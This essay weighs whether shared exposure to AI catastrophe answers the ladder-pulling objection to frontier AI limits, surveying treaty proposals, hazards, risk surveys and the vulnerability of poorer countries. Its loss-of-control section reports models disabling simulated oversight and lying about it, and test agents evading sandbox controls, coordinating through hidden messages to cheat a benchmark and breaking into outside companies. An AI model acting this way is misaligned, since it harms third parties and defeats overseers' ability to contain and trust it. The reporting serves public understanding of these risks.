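# Shared exposure to AI catastrophe as a reply to the ladder-pulling objection

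## The ladder-pulling objection and the reply from shared exposure

Critics who raise the ladder-pulling objection argue that restricting the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) would let the countries ahead in AI keep their lead by denying others the means the leaders used to get there. One answer, the shared-exposure reply, is that an AI catastrophe would cross borders and harm poorer countries too, so they have their own reasons to want the restrictions, whoever proposes them. Whether this reply succeeds depends partly on facts about AI and about poorer countries, and partly on what makes a rule fair.

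Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of it. A late-developing country is a low- or middle-income country that does not build frontier AI, which excludes China. The term covers both India, which has a large software industry and hopes to train strong models of its own, and small, poor states that will probably only ever buy AI from abroad. These countries may want different things.

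### The ladder in economic history

The ladder image comes from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist. Britain was then urging free trade on less industrialized countries, and List compared it to a man who reaches the top and "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up." In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Ha-Joon Chang (2002) applied the image to today's rich countries, arguing that almost all of them used tariffs and subsidies to build up their industries and that they now press poor countries to use neither.

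Britain is Chang's most striking case because it is known for free trade. From 1721, Robert Walpole's government raised duties on foreign manufactures, lowered them on raw materials and subsidized exports such as silk and gunpowder. *Kicking Away the Ladder*, a longer article by Chang in Foreign Policy In Focus, includes the tariff rates. Around 1820, about two generations into the Industrial Revolution, Britain's average tariff on manufactured imports was still 45 to 55 percent. By 1875 it was zero, while the United States, which was catching up, had a rate of 40 to 50 percent. Japan could not set such high tariffs because treaties with the Western powers capped its rates at 5 percent until 1911.

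Britain's free traders told poorer countries that free trade would benefit everyone, and List thought this doctrine of a common interest was a clever device. The shared-exposure reply has the same form ("the restriction is good for you too"), so anyone who has learned from List will want proof. The leading countries also restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, and the countries behind them responded with industrial espionage and smuggling. Controls on the export of AI chips look more like those machinery bans than like advice about tariffs.

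Not all economic historians accept Chang's account. In a review of the book, also titled *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin (2004) objected that growth in countries with tariffs does not prove that tariffs caused it. Chang studied only countries that succeeded, so his evidence cannot show whether the failures protected their industries even more. Irwin also denied that anyone had removed the ladder, since the main postwar trade agreement expressly allows governments to protect selected industries for the sake of development. Whoever is right about tariffs, a charge of ladder-pulling has to establish that the thing withheld is really a way up and that the rule really takes it from countries that could otherwise have used it, and neither is obvious for frontier AI.

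### What the proposed limits would do

A frontier limit is a rule that caps, delays, licenses or bans the training or release of frontier AI. The limits proposed in 2025 and 2026 differ a good deal in what they would leave open to countries that are behind in AI.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all intellectual tasks) to end in human extinction unless someone first learns how to control it. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit any new training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.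 Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a related scheme, a worldwide cutoff on computing power called the "Compute Pause Button."

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that came close to the American leaders in early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. That is four times the treaty's limit, so an Indian company could not do the same while the treaty was in force.

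Other proposals would ban a kind of system and leave the technical line for later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a call for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In September 2026 two American lawmakers, Sanders and Casar, put a version of the idea into a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence in the United States, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and commit the country to preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world," partly through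 export controls. The bill has little chance in the present Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), but it is a clear example of a proposed national law meant to affect people who have no vote on it.

Licensing is a third approach. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) modeled a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. In return, the agency would promote access to the technology and the sharing of its benefits.

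In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing," or slower progress in AI capabilities, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had come to this view because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek coordination across the world, including with authoritarian states. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, but President Trump rejected it, saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay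 there.

Amodei's limits on the rate of progress are frontier limits, but his evaluators are not in themselves, because watching a company does not slow it. He distinguishes pacing from a halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause infeasible and undesirable while asking for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained with some reason that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice. The White House's agreement with the companies at the end of September falls well short of a limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves."

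### Three complaints inside one objection

In its strongest form, the objection is that the leading companies trained their models under no cap, on writing and images from all over the world, and that they and their countries took the profit, the know-how and the military advantage. Now that these companies have passed a certain threshold, people in their countries propose to bar everyone else from passing it. The companies' existing models would stay in use. Latecomers would face the prohibition without having shared in the earlier gains, and the states that control the supply of chips would enforce it. The danger that is supposed to justify the prohibition also comes from the leaders' own laboratories.

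Critics of AI limits rarely make this whole argument, and most don't use List's image of the ladder. They make one of three complaints, each of which needs a different answer.

A frontier limit could delay development. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, a delay would mean more deaths, many of them in places where people still die of diseases that richer countries have under control. How much of this loss a frontier limit would cause is less clear. Belfield expected a single frontier training run to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, more than all but the richest companies and states could afford. Most late-developing countries, then, could not train frontier models with or without a treaty, but they stand to lose better and cheaper models from abroad. India and a few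 others would also lose the chance to build frontier models themselves. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise keep improving models below the cap.

A second complaint is that the limits would freeze a hierarchy of power, which can be true even if nobody becomes poorer. Under the draft treaty, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect to add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development." Most late-developing countries have neither. *AI: Promise and pitfalls* (2024), by the editors of the Malaysia-based magazine *Third World Resurgence*, argues that talk of extinction obscures the question of who controls AI. It describes a division of labor in which poorer countries supply minerals, data and badly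 paid labeling work while a handful of American companies, with Chinese ones not far behind, hold the computing power and the talent.

Similar worries come up in discussions that are not about safety limits. In Pakistan, Zeeshan Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, asked whether the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries, will own AI or merely rent it. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports that delegates at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 warned that advanced computing was concentrating in rich economies. These worries suggest how a limit that works through control of chips would look from outside the council, though they are not evidence of opposition to frontier limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, judges that even China, with far more bargaining power, will not sign a pacing deal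 that keeps it permanently in second place.

The remaining complaint is that the call to slow down is made in bad faith. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei, who is calling for a slower race, runs the company that is winning it and is preparing to take that company public. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, added that costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September proposals as fearmongering out of a "Cold War playbook." Amodei had given such critics something to cite when he promised that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

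The charge of bad faith is weak, though, when made against everyone who wants frontier limits. Sanders has no AI company to protect. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the downsides of their own treaty and would accept it. The charge does fit some proposers and some designs, particularly designs that slow the followers more than the leaders.

### The reply, step by step

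The shared-exposure reply has five premises.

1. Reach: some of the catastrophes that frontier AI could cause would harm people in every country. The relevant event is a global catastrophe, one that kills or ruins people on a large scale in many countries, with human extinction as the extreme case. One possible route is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them.
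2. Exposure: late-developing countries would lose heavily in such a catastrophe and cannot protect themselves by measures at home. How heavily depends on their vulnerability (how much harm a given hazard does to a population that it reaches) and on their resilience (a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover).
3. Effect: frontier limits would lower the risk.
4. Weighing: by these countries' own priorities, the reduction in risk is worth more than the limits cost them.
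5. Fairness: a limit that serves a country's own priorities does not wrong it in the way the objection says.

The effect premise is the reason late-developing countries are involved at all. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. On that view, a lasting limit has to bind countries that are far from the frontier today, so whether they consent or resist matters in practice.

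A little arithmetic shows how the first four premises fit together. For a given country, let L be what the catastrophe would cost it, Δp the amount by which the limits lower the probability of the catastrophe, and C what the limits cost that country. The weighing premise then says that

Δp × L > C.

Reach and exposure are reasons to think L is large, and effect is the claim that Δp is greater than zero. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country the equivalent of ten years of national income, and the limits lower its probability by one percentage point. Then the limits are worth up to a tenth of a year's income to that country, before discounting for how far in the future the losses are. L and C differ between countries, so the inequality may well hold for a country that only buys AI and fail for one that was about to build it.

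If it does hold, and the other premises are true, then the country has its own reasons to want frontier limits, but the limits may still wrong it. Suppose a man who has grown rich from a furnace persuades his village to forbid any new furnace, because a fire would burn every house. His neighbors may be right to vote for the ban, but they can still object that his furnace stays lit and that he alone decides what counts as a furnace. Their grievance about the ban's terms is real, and showing that the ban is in their interest does not answer it.

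The reply needs the fairness premise because of that gap, and this is the one premise that economics and risk estimates cannot establish. A country may accept a limit because the alternative is worse, and moral philosophers disagree about whether accepting it for that reason makes the terms fair.

The reply works best against the complaint about lost development, because the weighing premise compares that loss with a benefit to the same people. If the comparison favors the limits, the country gains more from them than it loses.

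The reply only partly answers the complaint about a frozen hierarchy. A lower place in the world has material effects, such as worse terms of trade or less military security, and these belong in C with the other costs. But much of the complaint is about standing, because some states must live under a rule that others make. No reduction in risk, however large, changes who sits on the council. On this point the reply depends entirely on the fairness premise, which looks weakest where a limit would last for decades and give latecomers no say.

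The reply has no direct answer to the complaint of bad faith. It can make the complaint less important, because a rule may benefit a country even if a hypocrite proposed it. But motives also affect how credible the warnings are, and many of the best-known warnings about frontier AI come from people who own part of the companies that build it. A government that distrusts them will think L and Δp are smaller than they say. Answering it with more of the same testimony would be circular, so the reply needs evidence that does not depend on trusting the leaders.

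The reply seems to appear only in parts, and no well-known work combines all five premises. Cecil Abungu and colleagues argued for something like the exposure premise in a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Scher and colleagues come closer to the full reply. They argue for the reach premise, since extinction would spare nobody, and for the effect premise. They also assume the weighing premise when they predict that other countries will join once they "understand AI risks better," but they don't work through any late-developing country's priorities.

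To persuade hesitant countries to join, Scher and colleagues would offer side payments in the form of security and access to AI infrastructure. If that fails, they would allow economic sanctions. Sanctions are in some tension with the claim that the limits already serve these countries' interests, but the two are compatible, because a country can want the limits to exist and still hope that others will bear the burden, as often happens with public goods. The introduction to the treaty lists drawbacks that include forgone benefits of AI, opportunities for authoritarian governments and losses to industry, but it doesn't list unfairness to latecomers.

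## Which AI catastrophes would reach every country

Four hazards matter most for the reach premise, the first step of the reply: an engineered pandemic, a large cyberattack, loss of control, and a war between great powers that AI sets off or makes worse. Each involves a chain of events that starts with a model in, say, California and ends with deaths or ruin in a country that built no such model, such as Malawi. If a border could stop that chain of events, the premise is doubtful for that hazard.

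The outcomes fall into three classes. Extinction affects all countries alike. Unequal global harm reaches every country but hurts some much more than others, as COVID-19 did. Concentrated harm falls mostly on the countries that build AI or use it most, and affects the rest of the world mainly through trade and prices.

The shared-exposure reply is strongest for extinction, because a government can conclude that its people would lose everything without knowing anything about its own hospitals, ports or power grid. It would need to know about those to judge its exposure to unequal global harm. If the harm were concentrated, a country with little AI in its banks and power stations could reasonably regard the danger as other countries' problem. But extinction reaches every country only by definition, so the argument there depends entirely on whether extinction is at all likely, and there is less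 evidence about that than about the likelihood of the other two kinds of harm.

The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel included nominees from Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The nominees gave technical feedback but did not endorse any policy. This breadth of input makes the report harder to dismiss as only the view of those leading in AI, though some of its evidence comes from AI companies.

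### An engineered pandemic

Someone could use an AI model to fill gaps in their knowledge, make a pathogen that spreads between people, and release it on purpose or by accident. Travelers could then carry it abroad before anyone recognizes the outbreak, including to countries that have no AI.

The first uncertain link is whether AI gives people significant help in developing biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94 percent of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several companies added safeguards to their new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

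However, answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the best models of mid-2025, with the misuse filters off, and 76 to use only the ordinary internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks, though the AI group got further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the fact estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be nothing or more than a doubling.

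The result was very different on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90 percent of them had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

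By 2025, AI had probably made the necessary knowledge much easier to acquire, but the practical skills only a little easier. The laboratory trial offers only weak reassurance, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. The models it tested are also now more than a year old, and a trained biologist would need less help with the practical work than these volunteers did.

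The historical evidence is mixed on whether closing borders can keep a pandemic out. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let passengers ashore from a ship out of Auckland and lost about a fifth of its people. New Zealand closed its borders in 2020 and kept COVID-19 largely out until it had vaccinated most of its population. But American Samoa and New Zealand are islands that could control every arrival, while Malawi is landlocked and depends on trucks and migrant workers crossing its borders. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from the region within days, but the variant still spread around the world within weeks.

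Closing its border can thus give a country time, but how it can use that time depends on its vaccines and hospitals. Borders don't keep out the knowledge, either. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its files) and run it on their own computer, and the developer cannot recall it. The person who misuses it might live in a late-developing country.

An engineered pandemic belongs in the category of unequal global harm. To cause extinction, a disease would have to kill everyone, even people in isolated places, which is much harder than spreading to every country.

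### Cyberattacks on shared software

Websites, banks and government offices all over the world run on the same software, so a flaw in it exposes many countries at once. In October 2026 there was a scare of this kind over PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites.

A 2024 audit had pointed to one of the two flaws. PHP's maintainers knew of no way to exploit it, disagreed about how to repair it and let the work stall for months (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's models to find a method of attack that people had not found without AI. The flaws could let an outsider run programs on a vulnerable server without logging in, according to a report from Johannesburg (Tredger, 2026, *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*).

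The maintainers released repairs on October 21, four days after attackers first tried to exploit the flaw (Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in (Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later in the month. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the wave of mass break-ins was in the end "largely averted."

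The episode is good evidence that countries share exposure to AI risks, but poor evidence that the result would be a catastrophe. A server in Lagos had the same flaw as a server in Berlin, regardless of who built the AI that found it. The fix was also available in every country and free to download, so protection depended on whether people installed it, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. AI also helped the defenders here, since the researchers reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more, and a limit on frontier AI could slow both.

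The best precedent for an attack that did get through is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread through the networks of multinational companies and disrupted the shipping firm Maersk's port terminals as far away as Mumbai. This held up some cargo in India, which had no part in the conflict. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

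A larger attack could hurt people by stopping payments, electricity or hospital care, and even poor countries differ in how exposed they are to this. Kenyans do much of their everyday buying by mobile phone, so a long failure of the payment system would hit ordinary households within a day. A district that runs on cash, paper records and diesel generators has less to lose directly, though it still needs imported fuel and medicine. Such an attack would cause concentrated harm or unequal global harm, depending on how far it spread. It seems unlikely to cause extinction unless it were part of something larger.

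### Loss of control

In this chain, a company trains a system whose goals conflict with what people want, and the system gets access to computers outside the company. It spreads or gathers resources faster than people can respond, and they fail to shut it down. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that is capable of undermining human control, has a tendency to do so, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

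Their evidence on the first two conditions comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs," some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work independently for long enough to escape control, although the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Bengio and colleagues also knew of no AI system that had carried out a complete real-world cyberattack without human help.

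By the summer both judgments looked out of date. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, a group of AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately left messages for one another in a shared software service, then divided up the work and passed on what they found. The first message dates from May 12. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but those who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI began to stop the tests and trace what had happened only after an alert on July 19.

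The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior and published a separate report.

Anthropic then went through 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a different cause for these cases. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. One model, whose written reasoning treated the task as an exercise, published a malicious software package. The package was public for about an hour,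 and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of these was a scanner at a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's goals and people's intentions). Anthropic was judging itself, but the details support its conclusion fairly well, although one model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real.

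None of this was a loss of control in the full sense. OpenAI could stop its agents once it noticed them, and Anthropic's models did not try to escape their tests, although the company did not discover the break-ins until July, about three months after the earliest ones. For the reach premise, it matters more that the incidents harmed outsiders. The security company had no role in the test, and Anthropic says the two affected organizations it was able to contact had not noticed the intrusion. Governments elsewhere learned of the OpenAI incident much as the public did. Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, relayed the company's disclosures in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), including that the agents had affected more outside organizations than OpenAI first said.

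Even a system that people had lost control of might not reach every country. A large AI system needs specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and most of the world's big data centers are in a few countries. If those countries cut the power in time, the system would stop. That would protect Malawi too, but Malawi would have no say in the decision. A less extreme failure might also stay where the system was in use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that less than 10 percent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so a system that failed inside power grids or financial markets might do most of its damage in richer countries.

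The argument that AI could cause human extinction assumes a much more capable system. According to this argument, the system would seek land, energy and materials for its own ends and treat people who might resist it as obstacles. If that is right, being poor or remote would at most delay the harm to a country, and not having built the system would not protect it. Most of the disagreement is over whether anyone will build such a system and fail to control it.

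### War between great powers

AI could contribute to a war in several ways. A government might attack because it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. Military AI could mistake an exercise for an attack and leave commanders little time to check. AI agents that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, could break into a rival's military network, and the rival could take it for a deliberate attack. These scenarios rest on reasoning about incentives and accidents, and the evidence for them is weaker than it is for biology or software. One precaution already addresses the most dangerous step, the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use them.

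The harm a war does to countries outside it is easier to document. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, wheat prices rose sharply and importers such as Egypt paid more for bread. A nuclear war could do far more harm. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. In their models, more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger in countries where no bomb had fallen.

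These figures depend on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a regional war and found much less cooling. Either way, the losses would be unequal. Australia grows far more food than it eats, while a country that imports most of its grain would have trouble feeding its people even if the cooling were mild.

Border controls and neutrality would not protect a country from the smoke of a nuclear war or from higher grain prices afterward. Some late-developing countries could also be directly involved in the war. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but do not build frontier AI, so a crisis that AI made worse could begin between them.

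### How likely the extreme outcomes are

Estimates of these risks vary enormously, and many concern outcomes other than the ones that matter here. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, conducted in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5 percent probability (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. For competition between developers or states, the average was 16.6 percent (12.0 to 21.6). With practical safeguards in place, the average was still above 10 percent for five of the 24 risks.

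Those intervals describe the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts disagreed by much more. The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. An event qualified if it killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or did comparable intangible harm, for instance to democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, nearly all in one country. So Malawi's government cannot read 21.5 percent as the chance that an AI disaster reaches its own people. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, which is different from a measured frequency.

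Estimates of extinction risk are lower and further apart. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist estimated about a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, was 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

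Wording strongly affects other answers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, points out that researchers' median date for very advanced AI moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labor instead of machines that could match people in most professions. It adds that nobody has a track record of predicting such a thing.

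Sceptics conclude that these probabilities should not guide policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, made this case in a 2024 essay. They argued that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because there have been many crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because they understand how asteroids move. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so a forecaster's number is only an opinion, however precise it looks. Another worry is that if a large enough imagined loss can justify a restriction however weak the evidence, it can justify almost any restriction, including one that suits the country proposing it. Some critics go further and call talk of extinction publicity for AI companies.

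Other sceptics dispute the scenarios themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI will never have the abilities it would need, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The events of 2026 count against both claims. OpenAI's agents cooperated for weeks without permission, and the alert that led the company to stop them came more than two months after their first message. But these incidents are not evidence for the later steps in the scenarios, from breaking into companies to killing everyone.

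The lack of a reliable number doesn't show that the risk is small, and governments often prepare for dangers they cannot quantify. But it does make the extinction version of the reply less likely to persuade a government with other urgent problems. The sceptics propose resilience instead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies should prepare to absorb failures and attacks, because attempts to restrict who can build powerful AI would concentrate power and make societies more fragile. A government that agreed would still have reason to fear a pandemic or a failure of shared software, but it would probably ask for vaccine factories, maintained servers and food reserves before it asked for a cap on training in California.

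## How vulnerability and resilience differ between countries

The exposure premise holds that a global catastrophe would hurt late-developing countries badly and that measures at home would not prevent the harm. A government that asks for vaccine factories and food reserves before it asks for a cap on AI training expects such measures to protect its people. The best evidence comes from COVID-19 and from models of famine after a nuclear war, and some of it counts against the premise.

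### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers usually treat risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of danger, such as a virus. Exposure is the extent to which people or property are in its path, a narrower idea than the exposure premise.

Suppose the same virus reaches a rich country and a poor one, each with ten million people. In the rich country, many people can work from home, so only 30 percent catch the virus, and good hospitals keep deaths to 0.5 percent of those infected. The country loses 15,000 people, or 0.15 percent of its population. In the poor country, 60 percent catch the virus and 1.5 percent of them die, which is 90,000 people, or 0.9 percent of the population. The poor country's infection rate is twice as high and its death rate among the infected is three times as high, so it loses six times as large a share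 of its people. If its population were much younger, it could instead lose a smaller share than the rich country.

Malaria is a real case of one hazard having very different results in different places. In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate the disease, mostly by spraying, using much the same approach everywhere. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that the campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in tropical Africa, where far more people were exposed and weak health services still had to treat existing patients while the money went to eradication.

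Resilience affects what happens after the first losses. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, measures resilience by how much welfare and basic functioning a society maintains over a given period afterward. A country that reopens its ports in a month loses much less than one that needs three years, even if the same number of people died in both at the start.

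### The case that poorer countries would fare worse

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes this case most fully. It defines highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people do, and argues that such systems would worsen the effects of weaknesses many poorer countries already have. Countries that rely on cheap labor could lose call centers and factories as foreign companies automate the work and bring it home. Armed groups could get autonomous weapons from foreign sponsors, much as both sides in Sudan's war reportedly get drones. Where courts and privacy laws are weak, governments could easily watch and threaten their opponents. People with less schooling and more trust in technology could be easier to manipulate, and models trained mostly on Western text could displace local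 cultures. The paper also warns of mass death, possibly extinction, caused by AI whose goals conflict with human values.

Of these six dangers, only mass death is clearly a global catastrophe, and only mass death doesn't depend on any weakness of poorer countries. Abungu and colleagues give a moral reason to treat it as a special concern for those countries: it would be particularly unjust for people to die because of a technology that others built and mainly profited from. The other five dangers also give poorer countries a large stake in AI, but a frontier limit would reduce them only to the extent that more capable models make them worse. Governments can already buy drones and surveillance software that run on older AI.

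Abungu and colleagues also doubt that a country could keep dangerous AI out. If a government blocked a model, people could reach it through a virtual private network, as they get around even China's internet controls. The computers running the model would probably be abroad, beyond the reach of local law. Regulators in poorer countries are short of money and expertise, and the paper's authors knew of none that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. (Brazil's data protection authority had come close in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts.)

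These are good reasons to think some models would get past a national ban. But a government that can't block a model can still limit the harm, for example by vaccinating people or making its banks keep offline backups. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies aimed at highly capable AI, and coalitions to put pressure on the leading companies and Western governments, rather than a cap on training.

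Ireri and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, tried to define when an AI risk is severe for an African country. Their main threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured over months, or an economic loss of 5 percent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). Hundreds of deaths within weeks would also qualify. The harm must be sudden, and it must be something that would not have happened without frontier AI.

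A threshold of 5 percent of a country's annual output replaces the thresholds of hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their safety policies. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 percent of annual output in the United Kingdom but about 150 percent in Kenya. For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, the 5 percent threshold is about $40 million.

The comparison with Kenya overstates the difference somewhat, because the same disaster would usually do less damage in dollars to a country with less to destroy. If a disaster cost each country 5 percent of its output, Kenya would lose $6.5 billion and the United Kingdom $180 billion. Kenya's foreign reserves, at about $10 billion, are larger than Britain's in proportion to its economy. But Kenya would recover more slowly because it has less insurance and pays more to borrow. A $40 million threshold is also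 too low to identify a global catastrophe, since São Tomé could suffer a national disaster of that size that affected no other country.

Staying offline gives only limited protection from AI. Ireri and colleagues describe how AI-written incitement could spread by radio, text message and word of mouth to people who have never used a chatbot, and how foreign organizations could use AI to make decisions about them. Health services in sub-Saharan Africa also have little spare capacity. Only 40 percent of health facilities there have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, below the 4.45 the WHO considers necessary.

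But greater vulnerability doesn't necessarily make frontier limits a priority. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, also say that vulnerability and exposure matter as much as the hazard, but they use this to argue against the usual focus on superintelligence. In their view, autonomous weapons, the loss of outsourced jobs and toxic electronic waste already threaten the survival of some populations, and concern about a distant AI apocalypse distracts from these threats. A government could agree with them that its people are unusually vulnerable and still give low priority to a treaty on training runs.

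### What COVID-19 showed

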